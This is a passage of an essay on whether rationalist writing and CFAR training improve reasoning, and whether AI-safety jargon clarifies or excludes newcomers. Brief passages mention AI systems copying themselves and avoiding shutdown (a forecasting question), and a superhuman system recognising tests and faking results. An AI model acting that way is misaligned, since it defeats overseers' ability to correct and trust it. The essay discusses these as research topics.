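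Adjusting for IQ only partly corrects for self-selection, because people who enjoy careful thinking differ from others in ways that IQ tests don't measure. The IQ scores were also self-reported, and many people left them out. In the 2024 census, only 66 people gave a usable score, and their average was 137.

People who had quit the forum were unlikely to see the census, so any of them whom the Sequences bored, confused or made worse at arguing are probably missing from the results. The number of responses also varied widely, from 1,195 in 2012 to 61 in 2020 and 558 in 2023, so a trend over time might only reflect a change in who responded.

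The survey's questions about skills have similar weaknesses. In 2024, 7 of 19 people who had taken CFAR classes felt very comfortable with goal factoring, one of CFAR's own techniques, compared with 19 of 169 who hadn't. A reader asked whether CFAR had made people comfortable or attracted people who already were. The organiser agreed this was a problem and compared it to counting press-ups at a press-up club, whose members probably liked press-ups before they joined. The question also measures how comfortable people feel with a technique, which is different from how good they are at it.

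### What happens when people get training

An experiment can avoid the selection effect by assigning the training at random. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, ran the best-known such experiment in forecasting as part of a tournament for the American intelligence community. For four years from 2011, volunteers gave probabilities for world events such as elections and wars. The project gave a randomly chosen group a short lesson on how to start from the record of similar past events, when to revise a forecast and how to learn from mistakes.

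Welton Chang, Eva Chen, Mellers and Tetlock published the results in 2016. The lesson took less than an hour, and the people who had it got Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those who hadn't. The improvement was modest but impressive for such a short lesson, and it held up across all four years. Practice and cognitive ability also helped, mostly independently of the lesson. The researchers couldn't say which parts of the lesson had worked.

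This supports the view that texts can teach reasoning, since a short piece of instruction improved judgements that could be checked against later events. It is only indirect evidence about the Sequences, though, because the volunteers were taught the exact task they then performed. They also practised on many questions and could see how they were doing. Readers of *Conservation of Expected Evidence* get no such feedback, and Yudkowsky thought his essays neglected practice.

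If an hour's lesson improves forecasts by 6% to 11%, as it did in the experiment, someone who recommends forty hours of reading the Sequences should be able to show that the reading does more, or does something different.

The tournament's lesson improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. The same improvement on the 2023 census's average score of 0.213 would be a drop of about 0.013 to 0.023, which is smaller than the 0.033 margin of error. So even if the Sequences worked as well as the lesson, the census would probably not have detected the effect, and its null result can't count as evidence that the essays don't work.

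CFAR has also surveyed its own workshop participants before the workshop and again about a year later. They reported modest improvements in areas such as well-being and conscientiousness, but the study had no control group, so we can't know how they would have changed without the workshop. People often sign up for such workshops when life is going badly, and many would have felt better a year later anyway. Participants had also paid for several days of training and may have wanted to believe it had worked.

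Even if the workshops caused all of the improvement, the study would provide little evidence about the Sequences. A workshop has instructors, exercises and several days of company, any of which could help someone who would get nothing from an essay. People can also become happier and more organised without being right more often.

### Openness to being wrong

There is very little evidence on openness to being wrong, which needs to be measured separately from calibration because a well-calibrated person can still hate admitting mistakes. The census has no question that measures it directly. In 2024, 108 of 205 respondents said they were very comfortable with noticing their own confusion, and 74 of 204 with speaking the truth against social pressure. The organiser did not believe the second figure because it was so much higher than the one for calibration. Neither skill is the same as changing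 your mind, and people who are bad at noticing their own mistakes are unlikely to report it in a survey.

Most of the remaining evidence is anecdotal. Quadratic Reciprocity credited the essays with making it easier to say "oops" about religion. In the discussion of the 2012 puzzles, a user who got the Anne question wrong argued that "unmarried" might not cover divorced people. Another replied that they had thought of the same excuse, then realised it hadn't occurred to them while answering. The first user accepted that this might be true of them too. Someone who had worked out the migraine question by cost per headache asked what was wrong with that, got several explanations, and thanked people for the correction.

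These exchanges are pleasant to read and rare on much of the internet. But it is easy to concede a point about a puzzle, especially in front of people who approve of conceding. One user said that many of the people they had met through LessWrong were impressively rational in their own lives, but about as many were terrible at it and talked themselves into whatever they wanted to believe. The user expected the second group to do very well on the 2012 puzzles, because they were good at never being obviously wrong.

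A researcher could measure openness by asking participants to estimate something, such as the probability that a policy reduced crime, and then giving them good evidence that points the other way. The researcher would compare how much participants changed their estimates with how much they should have changed them according to Bayes's theorem. The test should include subjects that participants care about, such as how dangerous AI is, because people can probably change their minds more easily about subjects that don't matter to them.

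### An experiment that would answer the question

The obvious experiment is to recruit people who have never read the Sequences and choose at random which of them will. The full book is so long that many people would give up, and those who finished would again be an unusual group. The Highlights would be more practical, since fifty essays of about 2,000 words each would take roughly seven hours to read.

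The study would need at least three groups:

- people who read the Highlights
- people who spend the same time on a good plain-English introduction to statistics and judgement
- people who spend it on well-written essays about something else, such as history

If the Highlights group beat the history group but only matched the statistics group, the ideas would be useful but newcomers wouldn't need to get them from Yudkowsky. Everyone would take the same tests beforehand, right afterwards and six months later. The tests would include at least a hundred calibration questions, some forecasts, the exercise on changing one's mind, and puzzles that the Sequences don't discuss. The researchers would publish their analysis plan before starting, so they couldn't pick out the one comparison in eighteen that looked good.

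For a rough sample size, statisticians often use this rule, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

people per group ≈ 16 × (spread of scores ÷ difference to detect)²

In the 2023 data, the standard deviation of Brier scores was about 0.075. If reading helped as much as the Good Judgment Project's lesson did at its best, the difference would be about 0.023, and each group would need about 170 people. At the lower end of the project's results, the difference would be 0.013, and each group would need about 530. Three groups of that size would require about 1,600 people, or about 2,100 if a quarter drop out. Paying 2,100 people $20 an hour for ten hours would cost a little over $400,000. Fewer people might well be enough, because scores on a hundred questions would depend less on luck than scores on six, and a test beforehand would let researchers allow for how good people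 already were.

The researchers would have to count everyone in the group they were first assigned to, including people who skipped most of the essays. Otherwise differences between finishers and quitters, like those in the census, would skew the comparison. People who read the essays only for money might also get less out of them than people who wanted to read them. To deal with this, the researchers could run a smaller version with volunteers who already plan to read the Highlights, and toss a coin to decide who starts now and who waits six months.

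LessWrong could run a study at almost no cost by showing the Highlights to a random half of its new users, but most people ignore reading suggestions. If the suggestion persuaded only an extra one in five to read the essays, the average effect would be a fifth as large, and the study would need twenty-five times as many people, or about 13,000 per group. The AI safety fellowships are a better place to run the study because they train many people, could assign the reading as part of the course, and have good reason to want to know whether it works.

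## Do the terms say more than plain English?

One way to test whether a term is worth learning is to replace it with an ordinary phrase and see what meaning is lost. The phrase should be the best one available, because a clumsy paraphrase can make a term seem more useful than it is. The comparison should also reflect how people use the term, which is often more loosely than it is defined.

### Update

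Bayes's theorem, the rule behind the word "update", is easiest to use with odds. A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4, because the claim has one chance of being true for every four of being false. To take account of new evidence, multiply:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that an AI company will delay its next model, and then you learn that it has cancelled the launch event. You think the chance of a cancellation was 80% if the company was going to delay, and 20% if it wasn't (the venue might have flooded). The cancellation is therefore four times as likely if there is a delay as if there isn't. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying those by four gives 4 to 4, so you should now put the chance of a delay at 50%.

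Other people could read the same news, agree that it is four times likelier if a delay is coming, and end up somewhere else.

| Chance before | Odds before | Odds after | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 4 to 99 | 4% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 4 to 4 | 50% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 36 to 1 | 97% |

If all four people say "I've updated on the cancelled launch", a listener can't tell their views apart. Someone who now thinks a delay is less likely, perhaps because they think companies cancel events when they want to release early, could say the same thing. The sentence leaves out the starting estimate and the direction and size of the change. "I now think a delay is about 50% likely, up from 20%" includes all three without the word "updated".

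People who say they are "updating" often leave out details such as how much their view has changed. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, an EA Forum post about forecasting AI, wrote "I am updating towards thinking" that the Industrial Revolution supported an argument less than they had believed. This gives the direction of the change but not its size. "I now think it supports this a bit less" would have told readers slightly more. People in a forecasting study do better because they have to give numbers. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) quotes one participant who "updated" from 60% to 30% on the chance of an AI catastrophe, partly because leading figures had signed a public statement about the danger. Another moved from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation. "Revised" would have worked just as well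 in both cases.

Bayes' theorem is more useful than the verb "update" because it shows how much to change your mind. *Collaborative truth seeking*, a list of advice on the EA Forum, tells readers to "update a little" towards other people's position if clear reasoning fails to persuade them. Suppose you are 80% sure you are right, and you think half of careful listeners would stay unconvinced if you were right and 80% would if you were wrong. By the theorem, one unconvinced listener should multiply your odds by 0.5 ÷ 0.8, which lowers your confidence to about 71%.

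Someone who knows the theorem can also avoid counting the same evidence twice, which is an easy mistake in a small field where people pass on the same news. Suppose five friends read the same announcement and each tell you about the cancelled launch. If you multiply your odds by four each time, your probability rises from 20% to 99.6%, but you should multiply only once.

"I've updated" can hide what changed when a belief is better described by a range of probabilities than by a single one. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that people know so little about AI risk that ignorance matters more than randomness. It describes a die that has a star on one side and might have one on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six. Learning that one of the three uncertain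 sides is blank lowers the maximum to three in six but leaves the minimum unchanged.

### Crux

*Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) describes CFAR's method for people who disagree. Suppose Leila thinks open AI models are too dangerous and Marcus thinks they are fine. They first make the disagreement concrete by asking whether a particular company should publish the weights of its next model (the numbers that make it work), so that anyone can download and alter it. Leila says no and Marcus says yes.

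Each then looks for a belief that would change their answer if it turned out to be false. Leila mainly fears that a novice could use the model to make a biological weapon. If it helped no more than a search engine, she would let the company publish. Marcus thinks it helps no more than that, and he would oppose publication if he were wrong. They have found a double crux, a question they disagree on whose answer would change one of their minds about publication.

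Before they argue about the crux, they check that the answer would change their minds. Leila imagines a trial with 200 novices, half of them using the model, that finds no difference between the groups. She notices that she would still object, because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are public and somebody might later find a dangerous use for them. The comparison with a search engine was therefore only part of her crux, so they start again with what happens when a company can't withdraw a model.

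In plain English, Leila could have asked, "Is there one question we answer differently that would settle this for both of us?" That covers most of what "double crux" means. The term is shorter, and it reminds two people who have practised the method of the remaining steps, such as checking that the answer would change their minds. The method has a weaker version for when only one person has heard of it, so the other person evidently doesn't need the word.

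Double crux may also work for a simpler reason. One commenter on *Double crux* suspected that the crux itself did little, and that people benefited from having something to do other than try to win. Dan, who worked at CFAR, expected the method to be especially useful for disagreements between two LessWrong users, two effective altruists or two co-founders of a startup. The people in each of these pairs already share a lot. Sabien labelled the version in CFAR's handbook "Preliminary/tentative".

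Scientists who disagree sometimes use a similar practice called adversarial collaboration, in which they design a study together and agree beforehand which results would change each side's mind. In a survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scientists who had tried it said it had changed someone's beliefs, 24% said it hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. These scientists could agree on what would change their minds without the word "crux", though their beliefs often didn't change.

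### A search for cruxes about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute combined the two ideas in 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause a catastrophe and 11 who were worried. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and effective altruists recommended most of the worried group. Both groups estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median estimate was 0.1% among the sceptics and 25% among the worried participants.

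The groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. They and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030, and the researchers turned the most promising into 33 quick forecasting questions and a few longer ones. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. From these estimates, the researchers calculated what each person should think the risk would be if the event didn't happen. The median answers to five of the questions show how rarely the two groups cared about the same things.

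| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' risk if it happens | If it doesn't | Worried group's risk if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 0.1% | 25% | 23% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 1% | 0.02% | 28% | 17% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 0.1% | 0.1% | 6% | 32% |
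| Experts picked by the worried group agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 24% |
| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year or more | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |

The first question, which asked whether METR (an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find this combination of abilities, was the best at bringing the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues paired sceptics with worried participants, and the middle pair's estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart. They calculated that learning the answer would on average shrink that gap to 21.48 points, a reduction of just over 5%.

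The 5% figure is for one question and one pair, and it predicts how much they will converge once they know the answer, so it doesn't show that cruxes in general explain 5% of the dispute. Several surprising events together could move people much further, but the study didn't ask about that. Rosenberg and colleagues also say that any single crux explains about 5–10% of the disagreement, but that range seems to come from a different calculation of how much of a participant's own uncertainty their best question would remove.

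The sceptics' low estimates also limited the result. A positive finding by METR would take the median sceptic from 0.1% to 1%, which multiplies the odds by about ten. The same evidence would take someone who started at 20% to about 71%. But the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance. Anyone who starts at 0.1% has to think a large increase is unlikely, because if they saw more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, their estimate today would already be higher than 0.1%.

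By the end, the worried group's median had fallen to 20% and the sceptics' had risen to 0.12%. But the sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the worried group. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said the reason was how policymakers and the public had reacted to AI, and the arguments in the study had little to do with their change.

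The search for cruxes did produce useful findings. People often argue about whether AI will speed up economic growth, but the median participant in both groups said that neither 4% growth nor a law requiring tests before release would change their estimate of the risk. The best question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's own summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, points out that probably no single question would bring people who disagree a lot much closer, because if one existed they would already disagree less. This is a serious problem for double crux, which asks people to look for such a question.

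Rosenberg and colleagues had to define "crux" carefully because people use it in several ways. For CFAR, a crux is a belief that would reverse someone's position if it changed. Rosenberg and colleagues meant a question whose answer would change someone's view a lot on average, weighted by how likely each answer is. Other people also use "crux" for an unlikely event that would be very alarming, which Rosenberg and colleagues call a "red flag". For example, if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1.3%, but sceptics gave this only a 0.25% chance. Many people simply mean "an important issue". A speaker can avoid the confusion by saying "my crux is X, and if I were wrong about it I'd support the ban", but the second half of that sentence explains the point without the word "crux".

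### Steelman

Suppose a bus driver says that governments should stop companies from building bigger AI models because AI will take everyone's job. A charitable listener assumes that "everyone" means many people in jobs like hers. A listener who steelmans her might say that a better reason to stop is that nobody can yet check whether a bigger model is safe. That may be a stronger argument, but the driver didn't make it and may not care about it.

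The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a different exercise in 2011, the Ideological Turing Test. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge reads typed answers and tries to tell a machine from a person. In Caplan's version, someone explains a view they reject, and they pass if judges can't tell that they reject it. To pass as the driver, the listener might have to say that a job gives people standing as well as money, and that a government cheque won't replace it.

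LessWrong's glossary defines a steel man as the strongest possible form of an opponent's argument, even if the opponent never made it. It has a separate term, "strong man", for the strongest argument that opponents do make. "The best argument for the other side" could mean either, so the two terms are more exact than the plain phrase. But people rarely say "strong man", so a listener who hears "let me steelman that" can't tell whether to expect the opponent's own argument or a replacement for it.

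Ozy Brennan argued in the blog post *Against Steelmanning* that people who steelman tend to rebuild an opponent's argument from ideas they already find attractive, so they end up with something close to their own view and learn little about what the other person thinks. They may also assume that the other side has no good arguments until they supply one. In 2022, Rob Bensinger wrote that steelmanning is useful in a narrow range of situations, but that most arguments should focus on the subject itself, on what would change each person's mind, and on being able to describe the other person's view accurately. He was also wary of charity, because assuming that people are more reasonable than they are is a mistake too.

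The forecasting study seems to contain a real case. Rosenberg and colleagues asked sceptics and worried participants for each side's three best arguments. The lists mostly matched, which suggests that the two sides understood each other, although some participants complained that the other group had misread them. But sceptics were much more likely than worried participants to list precaution, the idea that people should guard against extreme dangers even if they are improbable. Precaution is probably the best argument for concern if you think the risk is 0.1%, but someone who thinks it is 25% hardly needs it. The sceptics seem to have attributed to the worried group an argument that would persuade a sceptic.

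Defenders can reply that the driver might be right for reasons she didn't give. An official deciding whether to restrict large models should want the best case for doing so, even if it isn't in any of the letters on her desk. Steelmanning also makes sense when the opponent is dead or absent, or when someone wants to find the weaknesses in their own plan. It goes wrong when the opponent is present, because asking the driver "Have I got your view right?" would give her the chance to say no.

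### Slow takeoff

Some technical terms have misled the people who use them most, though technical terms should be the likeliest to be more exact than plain English. AI passes far beyond human ability gradually in a "slow takeoff" and suddenly in a "fast" one. Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, long assumed that "slow" meant the takeoff would take longer to arrive. Arnold (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, explained why a slow takeoff might arrive sooner.

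In a gradual takeoff, people use each generation of AI to help build the next, so progress speeds up early. In a sudden takeoff, AI contributes little to AI research until near the end. Suppose that in one world AI reaches a tenth of some dangerous level of ability in 2027 and then doubles every two years, so it passes the dangerous level before the end of 2033. In another world, AI stays at a tenth until 2035 and then reaches the dangerous level within a month. The first world has the "slow" takeoff, although its AI is at least as capable at every date until 2035 and becomes dangerous more than a year earlier. Scott Alexander makes the same point with graphs in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*.

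Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who popularised the term "slow takeoff", defined it precisely in 2018. In a slow takeoff, the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. That means a few years of growth at around 19% a year before any year of 100%. He summed up the implication as "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Yudkowsky called this phrasing "disingenuous". Both knew the definition, but they disagreed about what the takeoff was slower or faster than. Yudkowsky objected because people who expected a slow takeoff usually also expected AI to have a large impact later than he did, counting from 2021, while Christiano was counting back from the arrival of superintelligence.

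Arnold worried that policymakers would hear "slow" and think they had plenty of time. He preferred "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", and complained that people were still using the old terms seven years later. A commenter who agreed that the terms were confusing understood "fast" differently, as a steep curve. Others objected that people also use "smooth" for the steady improvement of chatbots, which is a separate matter.

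It is easier to say how long the takeoff would last. "A takeoff lasting several years" gives a minister the information that "slow takeoff" was meant to convey, and a speaker who also has a view about when it will start can add the date.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

The meaning of "alignment" has changed as more people have used the word. LessWrong user plex (2026), in *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, thinks that Stuart Russell coined it around 2014 for the problem of building minds that would remain safe even if they became far more capable than people. AI companies now often use it for getting a model to do roughly what its users ask. Someone can therefore say that alignment is going well and mean only that chatbots have become better at following instructions.

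Getting a model to follow instructions and aligning a superhuman system may need different methods. Engineers can test whether a model follows instructions, see what goes wrong and try again. According to plex, this won't work with a superhuman system, because it might recognize the test and fake the results, and a serious failure might leave no chance to try again. A model that obeys its users also isn't aligned in the original sense, plex says, if someone can use it to break another model's safeguards and do dangerous research.

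A commenter called that standard unreasonable because a safety researcher may need to write an attack to defend against it. The same commenter asked for evidence that today's methods would fail on more capable models. Another answered that governments could prevent dangerous uses by surveillance, as they do with nuclear weapons, so the model wouldn't have to. The two meanings also don't cover every case. One commenter noted that Anthropic trains its Claude models to refuse some requests, which is more than product alignment but may still fall short of what a superintelligence would need.

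The commenters also disagreed about the names. One preferred "local alignment" for a model that behaves well in conditions like those its makers know about, and "asymptotic alignment" for one its makers can become more confident in as it does more work. The author agreed that these were crisper, but another reader found "product" and "superintelligence" easier to understand. Someone else blamed the switch from "friendly AI", Yudkowsky's older term, to "alignment". The reply was that people would have watered down "friendly" too, or taken it in its everyday sense.

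One commenter, tired of people having to explain the danger, asked why everyone hadn't just read Yudkowsky and Bostrom and understood it. The commenter thought many people had read them, but many didn't seem to get it. A reading list can't establish a word's meaning for people who haven't read it, and many of the people who now say "alignment" probably haven't.

"Alignment" can mean several things, so Joe Carlsmith starts his series of essays on it by defining the version he has in mind. In conversation, a single sentence is enough. Instead of "alignment is going well", a speaker can say "today's models mostly do what people ask" or "we know how to make something much cleverer than us safe". Both are longer, but they are hard to confuse with each other.

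Even the meaning of "AI safety" is unsettled. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that most researchers would agree, if asked, that the term covers any work to prevent harm from AI systems. In practice, many treat research on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal and reserve the term for work on catastrophes. The paper favors the broader meaning, partly because the definition affects who counts as an expert and whom governments invite to discuss AI. If it is right, the way a term is used can exclude people even when everyone knows what it means.

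### Mechanistic

Mechanistic interpretability is research on the inner workings of neural networks. The word "mechanistic" describes both a method and a group of people, and Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe distinguished four uses of it in *Mechanistic?* (2024). The narrow technical use requires a study to show what causes a model's behaviour, while the broad technical use only requires it to look inside the model. The narrow cultural use refers to a particular community, many of whose members came from AI safety and published outside the usual academic venues. The broad cultural use covers everyone who does interpretability.

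Suppose a researcher can tell from a language model's internal activity whether a sentence is in the past tense. Her work is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one, because the model might contain this information without using it. If she switches off the relevant part and the model then gets tenses wrong, her work meets the narrow definition too. Yet if she is a linguist who has presented such work at academic conferences for ten years, people may not call her a mechanistic interpretability researcher, while a newcomer from a safety fellowship may get the title for the weaker first experiment.

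Harding and Kirk-Giannini say the subfield aims to give a fuller causal explanation than older work, such as pictures of which parts of an input mattered most. That is close to the narrow technical meaning. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the word came to have several meanings because researchers were divided into two communities that studied similar questions in parallel. They also say that academics who had worked on interpretability for years came to accept the label, so a reader can't assume that someone who uses it comes from the newer community.

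A funder comparing two proposals would learn more from "we switched this part off and the errors appeared" than from "we took a mechanistic approach". LessWrong users have had similar arguments about other terms, and the site's *Terminology / Jargon (meta)* page lists posts on "reward hacking", "zero sum" and "p(doom)" (someone's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster).

### Which terms earn their place

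Plain English can express every idea these terms do. Some terms save time among people who have learned the same definitions, though some save much more than others.

| Term | Best plain replacement | Where the term is worth keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Update | "I now think it's 50% likely, up from 20%" | Lessons and discussions that use Bayes's theorem |
| Crux | "What would change your mind?" | Quick conversations between people who know the narrow meaning |
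| Double crux | "Is there one question that would settle this for both of us?" | Exercises where both people have practised the steps |
| Steelman | "What's the best case for the other side?" | Testing an idea or a plan when nobody is there to speak for the other side |
| Slow takeoff | "A takeoff lasting several years" | Discussing older writing that uses it |
| Alignment | A sentence about which systems and what they should do | Naming the research area |
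| Mechanistic | "We changed this part and the behaviour changed" | Naming the subfield, or after defining it |

"Steelman" is the most useful of the conversational terms, since it has no one-word equivalent and outsiders can nearly guess its meaning from "straw man". "Crux" is useful too, but "what would change your mind?" is only five words long and nobody has to learn it. "Update" adds the least, because it conveys little unless the speaker also gives the probabilities, which make the word unnecessary.

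"Slow takeoff" fails Amanda Askell's test of whether a name is close to an ordinary description, because the ordinary meaning of the words is misleading. "Alignment" and "mechanistic" are harder to give up because so many organisations, courses and job adverts now use them. People writing those adverts could still say which kind of alignment they mean.

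## Does the vocabulary turn capable people away?

Experiments show fairly clearly that jargon puts off people who are reading about a subject for the first time. It is harder to tell whether AI safety's vocabulary drives away people who already want to work in the field. The most direct testimony comes from people who help them look for jobs. They mostly describe employers who want applicants to know the field, and knowing the vocabulary is only one part of that.

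### What employers expect applicants to know

Before writing the April 2025 advice for job seekers, gergo had talked to dozens of experienced professionals at effective altruism conferences. Many had taken an introductory course, decided to change career and applied for very competitive jobs. Employers turned them down early and without feedback, even for posts that were junior for someone with their experience. One applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy and was rejected in the first round without understanding why, but told gergo "Oh, I get it now" after attending a conference.

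gergo calls the missing thing "context" and admits that the idea is fuzzy. It includes knowing what the organisations do and how each expects its work to help, having volunteered, having written on the forums and having met people. It also includes 22 terms, among them "updating", "crux", "p(doom)" and "inside vs. outside view". (One idea is on the list twice, as "x-risk" and "existential risk".) By a rough count, eight of the terms are about reasoning or getting things done, and two of those, "leverage" and "bottleneck", would be familiar to anyone who has worked in a business. The others name ideas about AI, ethics or priorities.

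The nine-item reading list includes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the Highlights, with a warning that the full Sequences run to more than 2,000 pages and appeal mostly to veteran LessWrong readers.

gergo doesn't think every job requires all this. Context matters most for building up the field, big-picture policy and strategy, theoretical alignment research, management, and raising money from funders inside the community. It matters less for experimental research, communications, operations and specialities such as information security. The device tester from Manchester would probably be applying for a job of the second kind. gergo also expects some of the items to matter less as the field grows.

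Older applicants may have a harder time. For senior roles, gergo expects hiring managers to prefer someone with less experience and more context over a veteran they might have to argue with about which AI risks to prioritize. Managers will assume that an older person's mind is harder to change, and gergo thinks they are probably right on average.

Many jobs are never publicly advertised. gergo wouldn't be surprised if 30–50% of paid roles went to people outside open hiring rounds. Some employers ask their contacts for names, some start paying a volunteer, and some give a small contract to a person they met at a conference. Conor Barnes, a commenter, agreed but thought the share depended heavily on seniority, putting it above 80% for senior hires and around 20% for junior ones. The two sets of guesses are compatible if between a sixth and a half of all hires are senior. If they are anywhere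 near right, the main problem for senior outsiders is that employers don't think of them, and learning terms like "crux" won't help them get jobs they never hear about.

All of these figures are guesses. The post is based on conversations with applicants, most of whom had received no feedback and could only speculate about why they had been rejected. gergo also says that BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, often rejects promising people because their applications are poor. Many of them get in on the third attempt, but gergo can't tell whether they had gained context by then or had just tried harder.

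In the comments, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought gergo had overlooked plain prejudice against older people, which he said he had often met in effective altruism. He added that applicants have to signal left-leaning politics and atheism, which have no logical connection to AI safety. Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50 and works for Successif, a programme that helps mid-career professionals move into AI risk, said this didn't match his experience. He did have to learn how people in the community communicate, but found it much like any other change of field. He also said it had taken him a while to realise that being the only person in the room with different views didn't make him unwelcome.

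Others thought applicants needed real knowledge. Tom Rowlands, who worked at Open Philanthropy but was speaking for himself, said someone from venture capital might make an excellent grantmaker but would still have to learn the strengths and weaknesses of competing approaches to AI safety. This can take much longer than learning the main concepts. Another commenter, who hires people both inside and outside the movement, said that in any field it looks odd to claim a passion for a subject you haven't read about.

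Peter Drotos, a hardware specialist, had spent five to fifteen hours a week for two years trying to move into AI safety. He found his lack of context a problem mainly at the start, because the career advice and conferences that would have supplied it expected applicants to have some already. Someone who lives with alignment researchers in Berkeley can get that context from them.

The list itself might also do some harm. Chris Leong thought that it was too long and that nobody needed to look up Guillaume Verdon, whom gergo had listed among the field's opponents. gergo agreed and removed the name. Gruban had seen people with impostor syndrome spend too long studying concepts when something else was holding them back.

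Some people have tried to work around the barrier. One commenter introduces lobbyists with twenty to forty years of experience to organisations that need them for a single project, so the lobbyists can help without joining the community. David Kristoffersson wants applicants to know the concepts but does not mind if they don't know the names for them. He said he had set out to hire more widely because he thought AI safety groups hired too many insiders.

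No commenter described an employer rejecting anyone for saying "I changed my mind" instead of "I updated". This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because rejected applicants rarely learn the reason and people who gave up are unlikely to have read the post.

### How machine-learning researchers rated the introductions

Machine-learning researchers are among the most sought-after recruits for AI safety, and they already have their own technical vocabulary. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) randomly selected researchers with papers at three leading conferences and gave them eight short introductions to AI safety. About 28 people read or watched all eight. They rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

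Participants preferred technical pieces by machine-learning researchers. Jacob Steinhardt's blog series *More is Different for AI* ranked first, followed by an essay by Sam Bowman for language researchers and a talk by Gates about what AI researchers think. An essay by Ajeya Cotra ranked second from last and a talk by Joe Carlsmith last, although Gates and Burns said that both were popular among effective altruists. Participants complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. They wanted empirical evidence and to hear from AI researchers.

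That list of recurring complaints doesn't include jargon. Participants seem to have objected to what the introductions claimed and who was claiming it. Readers on LessWrong pointed out that Steinhardt's posts hardly mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so they may have scored well because they contained little to object to. Another reader suspected that the writers' standing mattered, since the same idea may seem deep coming from a respected colleague and speculative coming from a stranger, and wanted to repeat the study with the names swapped.

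The sample was also small. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates 5.4, and a commenter calculated that a gap of that size would arise by chance about 29% of the time if people liked both equally. The calculation treated the ratings as coming from separate groups, though the same people gave both. Everyone got the material in the same order, with Carlsmith's and Cotra's warnings in the middle.

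To test the effect of vocabulary, a researcher would have to write one introduction in two versions, with and without the community's terms, and give each version to half the readers. Gates thought a follow-up study was likely, but no larger version of the study seems to have appeared. Gates has since been involved with Arkose, which offers calls to professors, PhD students and industry engineers with experience in AI. Arkose chooses reading material specifically for them and keeps a list of safety papers they can filter by topic. This approach fits the 2022 results but doesn't test them.

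### People who speak English as a second language

About 400 million people speak English as their first language and 1.2 to 1.5 billion as a second, according to figures cited in EA Forum discussions. Many of AI safety's potential recruits therefore read its vocabulary in a second language.

An American who spent about three years at school in France, speaking halting French, wrote about being ignored or patronised by classmates and often having to hide anger and shame. Later, at a university with many international students, the writer noticed that people interrupted those students more often and dismissed their remarks faster, even when the remarks were better.

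The writer thought that something similar happened in effective altruism to people from outside science and engineering. They try to express their ideas in the community's language, misuse a term like "updating" or "outside view", and the listener decides that they aren't worth talking to. Experienced members often spot promising students in casual conversation, so a student who misuses a word could miss out on a mentor. The writer called the post a ramble and wasn't certain of any of this, but it is the clearest account on the forum of people mistaking fluency in the vocabulary for ability.

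Commenters disagreed about whether jargon is especially hard on non-native speakers. One thought it wasn't, because native speakers don't know the terms either, and said that removing jargon to help foreigners addresses the wrong problem. A non-native speaker replied that the effort adds up. In a meeting, native speakers can think about the ideas and the jargon, but non-native speakers also have to think about grammar and how their mistakes will sound, and may end up feeling like frauds when they disagree with someone. Both commenters can be right, because a term like "crux" may take two people equally long to learn but be a bigger problem for the one who was already struggling to keep up.

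Another commenter suggested that native speakers can more easily tell when a word is jargon. This probably matters a good deal for words like "update". A learner who meets "p(doom)" knows to look it up, but dictionaries give a different meaning for "update". WAMC's *The Dangers of Hidden Jargon in Communicating Science* (2017), a public radio commentary, warns that such words give listeners a false sense that they have understood. In the worst cases, the expert doesn't realise the word is jargon either, so nobody explains it.

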